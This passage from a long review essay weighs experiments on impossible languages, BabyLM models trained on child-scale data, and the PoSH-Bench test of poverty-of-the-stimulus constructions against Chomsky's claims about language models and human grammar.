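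This goes some way towards answering Marcus, because it concerns how a model produces the right behaviour. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge its limits. They examined only small models, and only in English, and the models were trained on more text than any child hears. They also cannot rule out that the blocking directions reflect something simpler, such as whether the first verb takes an object. A basic classifier given only the words of the first phrase sorted all 16 of their clearest examples correctly. That weakens the claim about two *and*s, but not the finding that these phrases share mechanisms with ordinary questions.

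### Is any of this about human language?

Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reject the whole line of research. They argue that language models only analyse strings of words and form no structures that determine meaning. Children go through stages in which they systematically use and understand sentences differently from the adults around them, and Bolhuis and colleagues see nothing like this when a model trains. They add that one company needed 70 megawatts to run 100,000 chips, while a brain uses about 20 watts.

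The comparison of energy use is weak because it concerns hardware efficiency, not what the system has learned. The point about children is much better, because two learners can reach similar judgements in different ways, and linguists want to know how humans do it. But it bears on whether language models explain human language, not on whether a chatbot has mastered English grammar. The claim that models form no meaningful structures does bear on that second question, but Bolhuis and colleagues support it by describing what the models are, without measuring their internal states.

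Futrell and Mahowald grant that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do, but they still think linguists can learn from the models. They draw an analogy with sharks, which find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins, which listen for echoes. If dolphins had scientists who could easily examine sharks' brains, those scientists would learn a good deal about what catching prey requires.

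Chomsky uses his story about the airline pilots to argue the opposite, that an airliner teaches biologists nothing about ants. But engineers designed the airliner's instruments and know how they work, whereas nobody designed GPT-2's treatment of *and*. Boguraev and Mahowald propose testing their idea on people by checking whether reading a phrase with one kind of *and* makes another phrase with the same kind easier to process. If it does, researchers will have discovered a fact about human language with the help of a language model, which Bolhuis and colleagues believe cannot happen.

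## Do language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones?

Bolhuis and colleagues also make the testable claim that human brains distinguish possible languages from impossible ones, while language models do not. An *impossible language* is an invented language that breaks a proposed universal of human languages, for example by having a rule based on counting words. Chomsky and his co-authors likewise wrote in their 2023 essay that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". They used this to support their charge that the programs' "deepest flaw" is their inability to say what could not be the case.

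Every known human language avoids certain kinds of rule, and linguists want to know why. A theory of planetary motion that allowed square orbits as readily as elliptical ones would not explain why planets move in ellipses, even if it fitted every observed orbit. Similarly, if a learner picks up possible and impossible languages equally well, nothing about that learner explains why human languages are the way they are. Linguists have looked for a kind of computing device that can describe all the languages a child can acquire and no others. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, a reply to the best-known experiment on the question, Hunter (2024) traces this aim back to Chomsky's work of 1965.

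Chomsky claims that an untrained network would learn English written backwards just as well as normal English. A network already trained on normal English will give backwards sentences a very low probability, much as an adult speaker finds them strange, but that doesn't contradict his claim.

### Counting words and finding clauses

Hunter illustrates the difference with English questions. To turn *The dog will bark* into a question, a speaker moves *will* to the front: *Will the dog bark?* Someone who had heard only this example might guess that the rule is "move the third word". But that rule turns *The dog in the corner will bark* into *In the dog the corner will bark?*

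The rule "move the first *will*" also fails. It turns *The dog that will chase the cat will bark* into *Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?* And "move the last *will*" fails on *The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark*. The correct rule depends on how the words group together. The speaker moves the *will* that belongs to the main clause, however many words the subject contains.

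A version of English that formed questions by moving the third word would be an impossible language, although its rule is simpler to state and compute than the real one. Hunter says that human languages are full of rules that depend on how words are grouped and cannot be restated as counting rules, while rules that can be stated only by counting are unheard of. Linguists usually conclude that the mental faculties children use for language cannot produce counting rules, so no child would ever develop a language that has them.

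The boundary between possible and impossible languages is hard to locate. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) gives the example of an English in which people say every sentence four times. Nobody speaks like that, but the reason may have nothing to do with an inborn capacity for grammar. Other kinds of language may be missing because of accidents of history or the need to communicate efficiently. Since linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language, experimenters use cases that everyone accepts, of which counting rules matter most to Chomsky's theory.

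### What people do with impossible languages

Kallini and Potts point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) that raising a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical. The human evidence therefore comes mostly from people who already speak at least one language.

*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes one of the earliest studies, from 1993, in which researchers taught Berber and an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) reports that Christopher and a group of ordinary adults all learned the natural parts of Epun. Only the ordinary adults eventually learned to negate a sentence by reversing its subject and verb, a structural rule that no human language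 has. No one mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word. The researchers concluded that Christopher relied on his language faculty alone, while the others could also use general reasoning.

In 2003 Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues taught native German speakers versions of Italian and Japanese that mixed real rules with impossible ones. One impossible rule formed a question by reversing the whole sentence, and another put the negative word after the third word. Real Italian has *Paolo non mangia la pera* ("Paolo doesn't eat the pear"), whereas the counting rule gives *Paolo mangia la non pera*. Mitchell and Bowers report that the participants mastered both kinds of rule but reacted faster to the natural ones. In brain scans, learning the natural rules was associated with activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, whereas better performance on the impossible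 rules was associated with less activity there.

Bolhuis and colleagues cite this study, and one from 2002 with invented languages, as proof that the brain can distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald reply that the participants learned the impossible Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. If learning both equally well disqualifies a language model, it would seem to disqualify the participants too.

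A follower of Chomsky can answer that the adults solved the impossible rules as puzzles, using parts of the mind that have nothing to do with language. The scans support this answer, and Hunter accepts that people may learn a counting rule in that way. But the argument then depends on how people learn impossible rules rather than whether they can, and a fair comparison would require researchers to examine the internal workings of the models too. Bolhuis and colleagues say that children cannot acquire patterns based on word order alone, but their source is Chomsky's own long-standing argument, and no experiment on adults can establish the claim directly.

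### Recurrent networks

Linguists made this complaint long before ChatGPT. In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that an early neural network for English past tenses could also have learned to form them by spelling the verb backwards, which no language does. In 2008 Sandiway Fong and Robert Berwick retrained a statistical program that analyses sentences on text in which every second sentence had some of its phrases in reverse order, and the program's accuracy barely changed.

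The experiment that the 2023 essay linked to was by Mitchell and Bowers. They used a recurrent network, the type that takes in one word at a time, with two layers of 650 units, and trained it on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. They also trained it on three altered versions of the same text. Each alteration began at a random point in the sentence, which a marker showed:

- *Reversed:* the rest of the sentence ran backwards, so that *The man whose dog barks likes apples* became *The man whose dog*, the marker, and then *apples likes barks*.
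- *Repeated:* a random word occurred 23 times before the sentence resumed.
- *Shuffled:* a fixed but arbitrary code replaced every remaining word with another, so *likes* might always become *copy*.

The test checked whether the network scored the singular or the plural form of a verb higher when the subject was on the other side of the marker. In the repeated version, the network had to count to 23 to predict when the verb would appear.

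| Training text | Original | Reversed | Repeated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verb form | 79.3% | 79.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| Standard error (points) | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that the network had no bias towards the grammar of human languages. The result for reversed text is striking, but the 6-point drop for repeated text has a standard error of about 5, so the true difference could be zero or more than 10 points. Mitchell and Bowers also tested the network only after 40 passes through the training text. A network could take much longer to learn one language than another and still score the same by then, so the test did not establish "equal facility" in the sense of equal speed.

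They also examined the network's weights. The network could distinguish singular from plural in a given sentence, but seemed to have no single concept of agreement that applied to all sentences. The weights that handled natural and unnatural structures overlapped heavily. In the 2003 study, by contrast, people's brains responded differently to the two kinds of rule.

### GPT-2 and twelve impossible Englishes

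ChatGPT is a transformer, but the essay cited no experiment on transformers. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues ran one in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). Using BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, they trained GPT-2 small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on twelve impossible versions of English and three controls, with five runs for each.

GPT-2 works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It divides *bookshelf* into *books*, *he* and *lf*, and most of the alterations applied to these pieces. Here are some of the results for *He cleans his very messy bookshelf*:

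| Version | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Fixed shuffle (one order for each sentence length) | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle in groups of three | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every second token first | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Reversal after a random marker R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| NoHop (control): marker right after the verb | He clean S his very messy bookshelf . |
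| TokenHop: marker four tokens later | He clean his very messy books S helf . |
| WordHop: marker four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

In the last three versions, the verb loses its ending and a marker shows whether it is singular (*S*) or plural (*P*). WordHop is the clearest example of the counting rules that linguists consider impossible.

Kallini and colleagues first compared the models' perplexity, which diverged after about 500 training steps. Shuffling every sentence into a new random order gave the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local shuffles. Among the local shuffles, perplexity was lower when the shuffled groups were smaller. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity of this set throughout training. The reversed versions were much closer to their control, and the three marker versions hardly differed, although the control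 again had the lowest perplexity.

These perplexities need some interpretation, because a language can be unpredictable without being hard to learn. Eight different words can stand in 8! = 40,320 orders. Suppose that only one of these orders makes a likely English sentence, and that speakers then shuffle the words at random. Even a perfect predictor could give the shuffled string only 1/40,320 of the probability of the original sentence, which multiplies its perplexity by

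$$40{,}320^{1/8} \approx 3.8$$

No learner could avoid this penalty. A fixed, reversible rule carries no such penalty, because each altered sentence *f(s)* corresponds to exactly one English sentence *s* of the same length:

$$P_{\text{altered}}(f(s)) = P_{\text{English}}(s)$$

A perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on English, a fixed shuffle of English, and English backwards. If GPT-2 does worse on one of the altered versions, the difference comes from how GPT-2 learns.

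Because the marker versions were so close in overall perplexity, Kallini and colleagues tested the markers separately. They measured the marker's surprisal where it belonged, and also compared it with the surprisal of the word that would come next if the marker were missing. The NoHop models did best on both measures. The models for the two counting versions also learned to predict where the marker belonged, but less well, and they did better when the count was in tokens than in words. People presumably don't count tokens, since no rule of grammar would put a marker in the middle of *bookshelf*.

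In the third experiment, the researchers ran a model on two sentence openings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They copied internal values from one run to the other and checked whether the model now predicted the wrong marker. In all three marker versions, information about the subject's number stayed at the subject's position through roughly the first three layers, then moved to the last token before the marker. The NoHop models reached almost perfect scores on this test earlier in training, at about 1,500 steps, but the models for the impossible versions developed the same mechanism. This result doesn't favour the view that models are like people, because the scans from 2003 suggest that people handle natural and impossible rules differently.

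Kallini and colleagues attribute GPT-2's preference to *information locality*, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. Real languages have this property, and shuffling destroys it. Nearby words may be easier to use for a model that predicts each word from those before it.

### Which comparisons count?

Five years after their own experiment, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that Kallini and colleagues made the task hard in the wrong way. Randomly shuffled words have no structure to learn, so they are not a language. The fixed shuffles have structure, but they use a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, so the model has to learn many languages at once. GPT-2 learned most of the other impossible versions almost as easily as English, including the partial reversal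 that Mitchell and Bowers had devised.

Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 study with Kallini, reply that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe it. They say that every impossible version was harder to learn than its control, not just two, and that they never denied that models have inductive biases. They had argued that GPT-2's biases match some features of human language.

Both descriptions of the results are accurate. The gaps are all in the same direction, but the large ones come from shuffles that any learner would find hard, and the gaps for reversal and counting are small. Bowers and Mitchell are clearly right about the random shuffle, because part of its high perplexity is unavoidable for any learner. GPT-2 does have real difficulty with the fixed shuffles, but this tells us little about grammar in particular.

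Bowers and Mitchell also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show roughly that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They conclude that a model's failures on some artificial languages are unremarkable, while its successes on impossible ones show that it is a bad model of people. But the same theorems count against the essay's statement that these programs are "unlimited" in what they can learn, because every learner has limits. The important question is whether a model's limits are the same as a child's.

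Hunter makes the most precise objection, which concerns the marker versions. In NoHop the marker stands next to the verb, and in WordHop it stands four words away. If a model does worse on WordHop, the cause could be the counting or just the distance. Linguists claim that people can handle long-distance rules based on structure but not those based on counting, which is different from claiming that people prefer adjacent words to counting. Both artificial languages also keep all the structural rules of ordinary English, so comparing them cannot show whether GPT-2 prefers structure.

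He suggests a new language in which the marker goes after the verb's object, for comparison with WordHop:

| Counting rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|
| He clean the bookshelf with glee S | He clean the bookshelf S with glee |
| He clean it with a big S red broom | He clean it S with a big red broom |
| He clean the bookshelf that is S messy | He clean the bookshelf that is messy S |

The structural rule always puts the marker at the end of the object, whether that is one, two or five words from the verb. A learner with human preferences should find this easier than counting to four. The experimenter would also have to match the average distance in the two languages, or a preference for short distances could look like a preference for structure.

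The test is harder to build than it looks because a program has to identify the object of every verb, and linguists disagree about some cases. Hunter also sketches an alternative that leaves the structural language unchanged and counts from the position where an auxiliary such as *will* would stand. Kallini and Potts accept that his pairs raise the right question, and they ask which kinds of language model would show the human pattern. Until someone runs the experiment, the 2024 results are good evidence that GPT-2 learns some languages more easily than others, but not that this difference is the one Chomsky was talking about.

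### From English to nine languages

In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the experiments to other languages and found that GPT-2 tended to learn real languages more easily than impossible ones. But Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, note that one impossible version of Italian had lower perplexity than real Italian. Tianyang Xu and colleagues, also in 2025, tested word orders that are unusual rather than impossible. Their models had trouble with some of them, but the researchers warned that mistakes in constructing the altered texts might explain some or all of this difficulty.

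Leivada and colleagues instead tested impossible sentences within English. They compared *a glass of cold water* with the ungrammatical *a glass of water cold*, the odd *a glass of cold tears* and the absurd *a glass of cold laptops*. Across eight models, the absurd sentences were consistently less probable than the ungrammatical ones, which were about as probable as the odd ones. This is further evidence that probability is not the same as grammaticality, but the test did not measure how easily a model would learn a language in which *water cold* was correct.

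The largest challenge to the 2024 results came from Ziv and colleagues in October 2025. They trained GPT-2 on Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, with 90 million tokens per language, mostly from recent copies of Wikipedia. They altered each language in six ways: two shuffles, two reversals, a swap of the first and third words of every sentence, and a shift of a marker to three tokens away from the verb. This gave 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible one.

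The real language had the lower average perplexity in 28 of the 54, almost exactly half. A result at least that far from an even split would occur by chance about 89% of the time (p = 0.892). The type of alteration made a large difference:

| Alteration | Languages in which the real version was easier |
|---|---|
| Swapping neighbouring tokens | 8 of 9 |
| Full reversal | 2 of 9 |
| Swapping the first and third tokens | 2 of 9 |
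| The other three combined | 16 of 27 |

In most cases, the two learning curves almost coincided. Ziv and colleagues also looked for a boundary across languages, but each real language clustered with its own impossible versions. Russian and Italian, for instance, had higher perplexity than every impossible version of the other seven languages.

That comparison across languages is weak evidence, because perplexity depends on how a language builds its words. Ziv and colleagues counted whole words as tokens in every language, and they acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged languages with many word endings. The comparisons within each language are more informative but also limited. Counting only the direction of each difference gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and several of the 54 comparisons share the same baseline. Each model took about an hour to train and the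 whole study took about 81 hours, which implies a single run for each of its 81 texts, compared with five in Kallini and colleagues' study.

Ziv and colleagues list further differences that might explain the disagreement, including the size of the training text and the learning rate schedule. They argue that a genuine bias should survive such changes. This is a strong point, and I find no good answer to it in the replies. If GPT-2 learns real languages more easily only under some training settings, that advantage cannot explain why people everywhere speak them.

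### New experiments in 2026

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with a recurrent network, an older type of model, on two impossible versions of English. One reversed whole sentences. The other added *NOT* to the beginning of sentences with an even number of words and to the end of those with an odd number, so *The girl is given cats* became *The girl is given cats NOT*.

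They first trained the models on 10,000 simple sentences that a program had generated, then on BabyLM. The figures below are GPT-2's final *loss*, its average surprisal per token, so lower is better.

| Training text | Simple sentences | BabyLM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 0.83 | 2.81 |
| *NOT* placed by odd or even length | 1.63 | 2.73 |
| Reversed | 1.81 | 3.54 |

On the simple sentences, GPT-2 did much better with ordinary English than with either altered version. On BabyLM, the counting rule was no longer at a disadvantage, but reversal still roughly doubled the perplexity. The recurrent network showed much smaller differences on both sets of text. This fits the 2020 result and suggests that the preference depends on the network's design.

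Wang and Ma note that they trained only one model for each condition, which rules out any statistical test. The ordinary English text also contained no added *NOT*, so unlike NoHop, it was not a matched control. Studies also disagree about reversed English. Kallini and colleagues found it slightly harder to learn than the control, Ziv and colleagues found it slightly easier, and Wang and Ma found it much harder. A perfect predictor would do equally well on both, so these differences must reflect details of the models and their training.

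In a 2023 interview that Kallini and colleagues quote, Chomsky said that language models' inability to separate possible from impossible languages "can't be modified". Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, tried to modify it by giving a human-like bias to Pythia-1B, a transformer with about a billion parameters. Before training the model on any English, they trained it for 500 steps on artificial strings that contained no words but encoded tree structures from Chomsky's recent theories, including agreement and moved phrases. They then trained it for 25,000 steps on ordinary web text.

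This short preparation made the model more resistant to reversed text than a similar preparation with nested brackets did. So this resistance is not fixed for all language models, although it is only one part of what Chomsky had in mind. The experiment also reflects well on his theories, since the structures that made the difference came from them.

In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) tested which word order models prefer when their training text has no examples of it, rather than testing impossible languages. English speakers say *two fluffy dogs*, not *fluffy two dogs*. The researchers removed every noun phrase with more than one modifier from a training text of 100 million tokens and substituted versions with one modifier each. The models never saw *two* and *fluffy* in the same noun phrase, but they still preferred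 the human order in 70% to 76% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

This is closer to the situation of a child who has to extend a rule beyond what they have heard. People in similar experiments also prefer such orders, and the strength of association between particular modifiers and nouns did not explain the models' choices. But people's preference is usually strongest for phrases like *these fluffy dogs*, where the models' preference was weakest.

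### What the results could explain

If language models learned every impossible language as easily as its natural counterpart, the way they learn could not explain why no human language has rules that depend on counting words. That would remove one rival to Chomsky's explanation, that the limit is inborn, but it would not prove him right, because some universals may come from the demands of communication. A trained model could still be useful to linguists, as the work on islands suggests, but its learning process could not serve as a theory of how children learn language.

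Suppose that models learned Hunter's structural rule more easily than his counting rule, in many languages and with many settings. Then a learner without built-in grammar would have a preference that linguists attribute to universal grammar, and the absence of counting rules from human languages would no longer be good evidence that children need machinery specific to language. Children might still have such machinery, and might need it to learn from far less text than models do.

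GPT-2 has trouble when an alteration scatters related words, but its preference between real languages and milder alterations is small and unstable. The results so far therefore support neither conclusion. Kallini and Potts propose studying where models differ from people as well as where they match. Current models have effectively perfect memory over long stretches of text, so researchers could restrict that memory and see whether the models become more like people. This plan is sensible, but using the models as tools for finding an explanation means accepting Chomsky's point that they do not yet provide one.

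These experiments compare a model's score on one language with its score on another, so they don't measure how capable the model is. Two equal scores can both be low or both be high. Mitchell and Bowers took their network's success with reversed text as a sign of spare capacity. Wang and Ma chose a small model partly because they expected much larger ones to learn impossible languages through sheer memory. If Wang and Ma are right, more powerful models will do worse on Chomsky's test.

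Mita and colleagues have the most direct evidence that a model's resistance to impossible languages is separate from its skill at English. Their model needed 29% fewer training steps to reach a given loss when it was first trained on Chomskyan structures. Training first on nested brackets saved just as many steps but produced less resistance to reversed text. On a standard test of English grammar, the more resistant model scored 75.5%, against 75.8% for a model with no such preparation. Chomsky therefore needs a further premise to infer the limits of chatbots from impossible languages, since being able to decipher a message written backwards doesn't make a person worse at English.

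## Can grammar be learned from as much language as a child hears?

In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Chomsky argues that children hear too little evidence to learn certain grammatical rules without inborn knowledge. Researchers can't control everything a child hears, but they can choose every word that a language model trains on. In recent years, several groups have trained models on roughly as much language as a child hears and tested them on these rules.

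### Two rules for asking a question

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the argument in steps that amount to the following:

1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. The sentences the child hears are limited in number, messy and sometimes ambiguous, and they fit most of the wrong rules as well as the right one.
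3. Children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could pick out the right rule from such evidence.
5. Therefore, children must have inborn biases, specific to language, that guide them to it.

The classic case is the yes-or-no question. As in Hunter's examples, English speakers move the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, not the first auxiliary in the sentence: *The man who did read the book will leave* becomes *Will the man who did read the book leave?*

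Most questions children hear are simpler. *Will the man leave?* corresponds to *The man will leave*, which has only one auxiliary, so both rules produce the same question, and hearing more questions like it wouldn't show a child which rule is right. A question whose subject contains its own auxiliary would help, such as *Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?* Yang and colleagues cite a 2002 count by Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang, which put sentences of this type at less than 0.1% of speech to children.

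That is rare, but it may still be a lot of sentences. If a child hears 30 million words by the age of five, in sentences averaging six words, that makes 5 million sentences, and 0.1% of them is 5,000. A defender of the argument can answer that 0.1% is an upper limit, and that a small child may not be able to analyse such long questions.

The argument is stronger for *wanna*. People shorten *want to* in *Who do you wanna kiss?* But when they ask which person you would like to see laugh, they say *Who do you want to laugh?* and never *Who do you wanna laugh?* The usual explanation is that *who* is the subject of *laugh*, so it belongs between *want* and *to*, and the gap it leaves there blocks the contraction. Parents don't tell children this, yet by three years and eleven months children judge such sentences as adults do, although they may still make mistakes in their own speech.

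### Piantadosi's claim and Chomsky's reply

In 2023 Steven Piantadosi argued that modern machine learning has "subverted and bypassed the entire theoretical framework of Chomsky's approach". The linguist Daniel Everett said that ChatGPT had falsified the claim that people need innate principles to learn a language, because a program with no built-in grammar had learned one from massive data. The sociologist Ramin Mirfakhraie put both statements to Chomsky in an interview that May, *ChatGPT and human intelligence* (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie, 2023).

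Chomsky replied that neither critic seemed to know the research on how children learn to speak. Experiments have shown that very young children understand far more of their language's grammar than they use. He added that Charles Yang's statistical studies had found that the evidence available to children is very sparse, especially given *Zipf's law*, the tendency for a few words to make up most of any text while most words rarely occur. He called it "absurd beyond discussion" to expect models that scan "astronomical amounts of data" to shed light on how children learn language.

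The quantities support Chomsky. Yang and colleagues report three estimates of how many words children hear by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. Large language models typically train on trillions of words (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*). At 30 million words every five years, a child would need about 170,000 years to hear one trillion. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz made the same objection in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, their reply to Piantadosi. ChatGPT's fluency therefore doesn't refute an argument about learning from little evidence, and Everett concedes the difference in quantity with his phrase "massive data".

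But Chomsky called the amount of data a minor problem, and researchers can fix it by training a model on less text. His more serious objection was that language models are "incapable in principle" of telling us how people acquire language, because they learn impossible languages just as well as real ones. The experiments of 2024 to 2026 do not support a claim that strong.

### What a model's success would prove

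The argument's weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. A general-purpose learner might find the right rule even if nobody can see how it would. If a model with no built-in grammar learned the rule for questions from the sentences a child hears, it would be such a learner, and the argument would fail for that rule.

Children might still learn the rule differently. They might have an inborn bias that speeds up learning, even though the evidence would have been enough without it.

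A model's failure proves less than its success, because it rules out only one design with one method of training. Futrell and Mahowald give a good example. In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same sentences but a different and, in Futrell and Mahowald's view, more realistic training objective, and their models learned the structural rule. Anyone who had taken the first result as proof that networks need built-in grammar would have been wrong. (The sentences were artificial, so the second result doesn't show what a model would learn from real speech.)

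Researchers can also disagree about what counts as having no built-in grammar. Engineers kept the transformer design because it worked well on language, so its inductive bias may suit grammar. If so, its success would show that the biases useful for learning grammar can be fairly general.

Yang and colleagues note that blind children learn language too, so sight can't be essential. It may well help, though, and some people think that seeing what others are talking about gives children an unfair advantage over a model trained on text.

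### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers have run the *BabyLM challenge*, an annual competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a separate track. By the estimates above, 10 million words is near the low end of what a five-year-old has heard, and 100 million is more than any five-year-old has heard.

The main grammar test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. Individual people agree with its answer key close to 90% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people agrees 96% of the time. GPT-BERT, the best model that Bazin and colleagues found, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, so most of what these models learn about common grammar comes from the first 10 million words.

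GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence. Models trained on the second task can use the words on both sides of the gap, and they have done best in the competition. But Bazin and colleagues point out that a speaker, like a next-word predictor, has to produce words in order. The best plain next-word predictor in their survey, a GPT-2 trained on 100 million words, scored 75%.

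The third round, in November 2025, is the latest with published results. It attracted 32 models. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, compare the entries with GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which the organisers had retrained under the new rules. These are the best average scores on a set of language tasks that includes BLiMP:

| Track | Best new entry | Best version of GPT-BERT |
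|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 |

In the larger track, no competitor matched the previous year's winner on these tasks. But some of the models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Models of that size train on far more text, so the extra text seems to add little to this skill.

The fourth round is under way, with a workshop due in late October 2026. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new multilingual track in *BabyLM Turns 4*. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper on a model trained only on French, reports that the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard as of May was 80.75%, in the 100-million-word track.

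Even when these models train on no more words than a child hears, their training differs from a child's experience. Most of them go through their text several times. The third round capped this at ten passes, which still lets a model in the larger track process a billion words. The organisers of earlier rounds defended repeated passes by arguing that people can revisit what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence that children learn grammar that way. The text also differs from what a child hears. About 29 million of the 100 million words in the 2025 collection come from conversations with children, and the rest from sources such as film subtitles, children's books and simplified Wikipedia articles. Entrants could also supply their own text. The original GPT-BERT took two-thirds of its training text from educational web pages and a collection of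 machine-written material, and only about 10% was child-directed speech.

BLiMP also doesn't test Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which concerns constructions for which the decisive evidence is rare or missing. Most of the constructions in BLiMP occur in any large sample of English.

### Questions and islands

In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained a recurrent network and a transformer on about 9.6 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. They then tested the models on the classic case, turning statements into questions. Bazin and colleagues report that the models failed to follow the structural rule.

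A test from the first BabyLM round suggests the same. It measures whether a model tends to generalise from surface features, such as whether *the* comes before *a*, or from grammatical ones, such as whether the main verb ends in *-ing*. The winner of the 100-million-word track had a weak bias towards grammatical features. Most of the other entries, including the winner of the smaller track, had a bias towards surface features.

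The evidence on *wh*-questions, those that begin with words such as *what* and *who*, is more divided. In 2024 Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy reported that language models respect many syntactic islands, the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot normally move out of. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested the exceptions in the same year. (Katzir had also written a reply to Piantadosi, in which he argued that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition.)

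One exception is the *parasitic gap*. *Which letter did he burn the photo without reading?* is bad, because *which letter* belongs after *reading*, inside an island. But *Which letter did he burn without reading?* is fine. Here *which letter* also belongs after *burn*, outside the island, and this somehow makes the gap inside acceptable. The other is *across-the-board movement*. *What did she bake cookies and sell?* is bad, but *What did she bake and sell?* is good, because *what* fills a gap in both halves.

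Lan, Chemla and Katzir used several models, including the two that Yedetore and colleagues had trained on speech to children. According to Bazin and colleagues, those two scored hardly better than guessing on the exceptions, which means they had not learned the rule that people follow. This result doesn't contradict Wilcox and his co-authors, because a model can learn that gaps in islands are bad without learning when they become acceptable.

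Models' success on ordinary islands also depends on how much text they are trained on and how strict the test is. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words failed to learn two common types of island. By then, researchers had used so many combinations of rule, training text and test that their results were hard to compare.

### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues built PoSH-Bench to put the main cases into one test. It has 500 minimal pairs for each of nine constructions, which belong to four groups:

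| Phenomenon | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| *Wanna* | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

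*Binding* concerns which noun a word such as *herself* can refer to. In the example, *herself* has to refer to the girl, because *the girl* is the subject of *likes*.

The researchers assembled training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, to cover the range of estimates of how much language a five-year-old has heard, and one of 100 million words for an older child. About three-quarters of each smaller set is transcribed speech. They also made a version of the sets without the most helpful evidence, using a program to remove every question with a relative clause attached to its subject and every sentence in which two or more nouns or pronouns came before a word such as *herself*. They deliberately let it remove too much. When they checked 1,000 remaining sentences for each phenomenon, they found no helpful questions and six helpful examples of binding.

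They trained GPT-2-type transformers on the filtered sets, three times for each size, and scored the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The 100-million-word set was unfiltered. For comparison, the table includes OpenAI's original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, and its much larger GPT-5.4, whose scores are averaged here over the constructions in each group.

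| Phenomenon | 10M | 30M | 50M | 100M | GPT-2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 98.8 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 99.7 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 | 91.6 |
| Average | 63.6 | 63.6 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 73.7 | 96.4 |

The transformers trained on 10 million words, with almost no direct evidence, did better than guessing on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues conclude that this challenges the assumption that children hear too little to learn such rules without innate constraints. Putting the helpful sentences back at their natural rate did not raise the average score at any size, so the models learned what they did mostly from other sentences.

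Evidence for a rule can be indirect. A learner that hears *The boy who is in the corner is smiling* and *He is smiling* may work out that *the boy who is in the corner* plays the same grammatical role as *he*. It can then form *Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?* on the model of *Is he smiling?*, without having heard a question like it. Step 2 of the argument looks weaker if children can use evidence of this kind.

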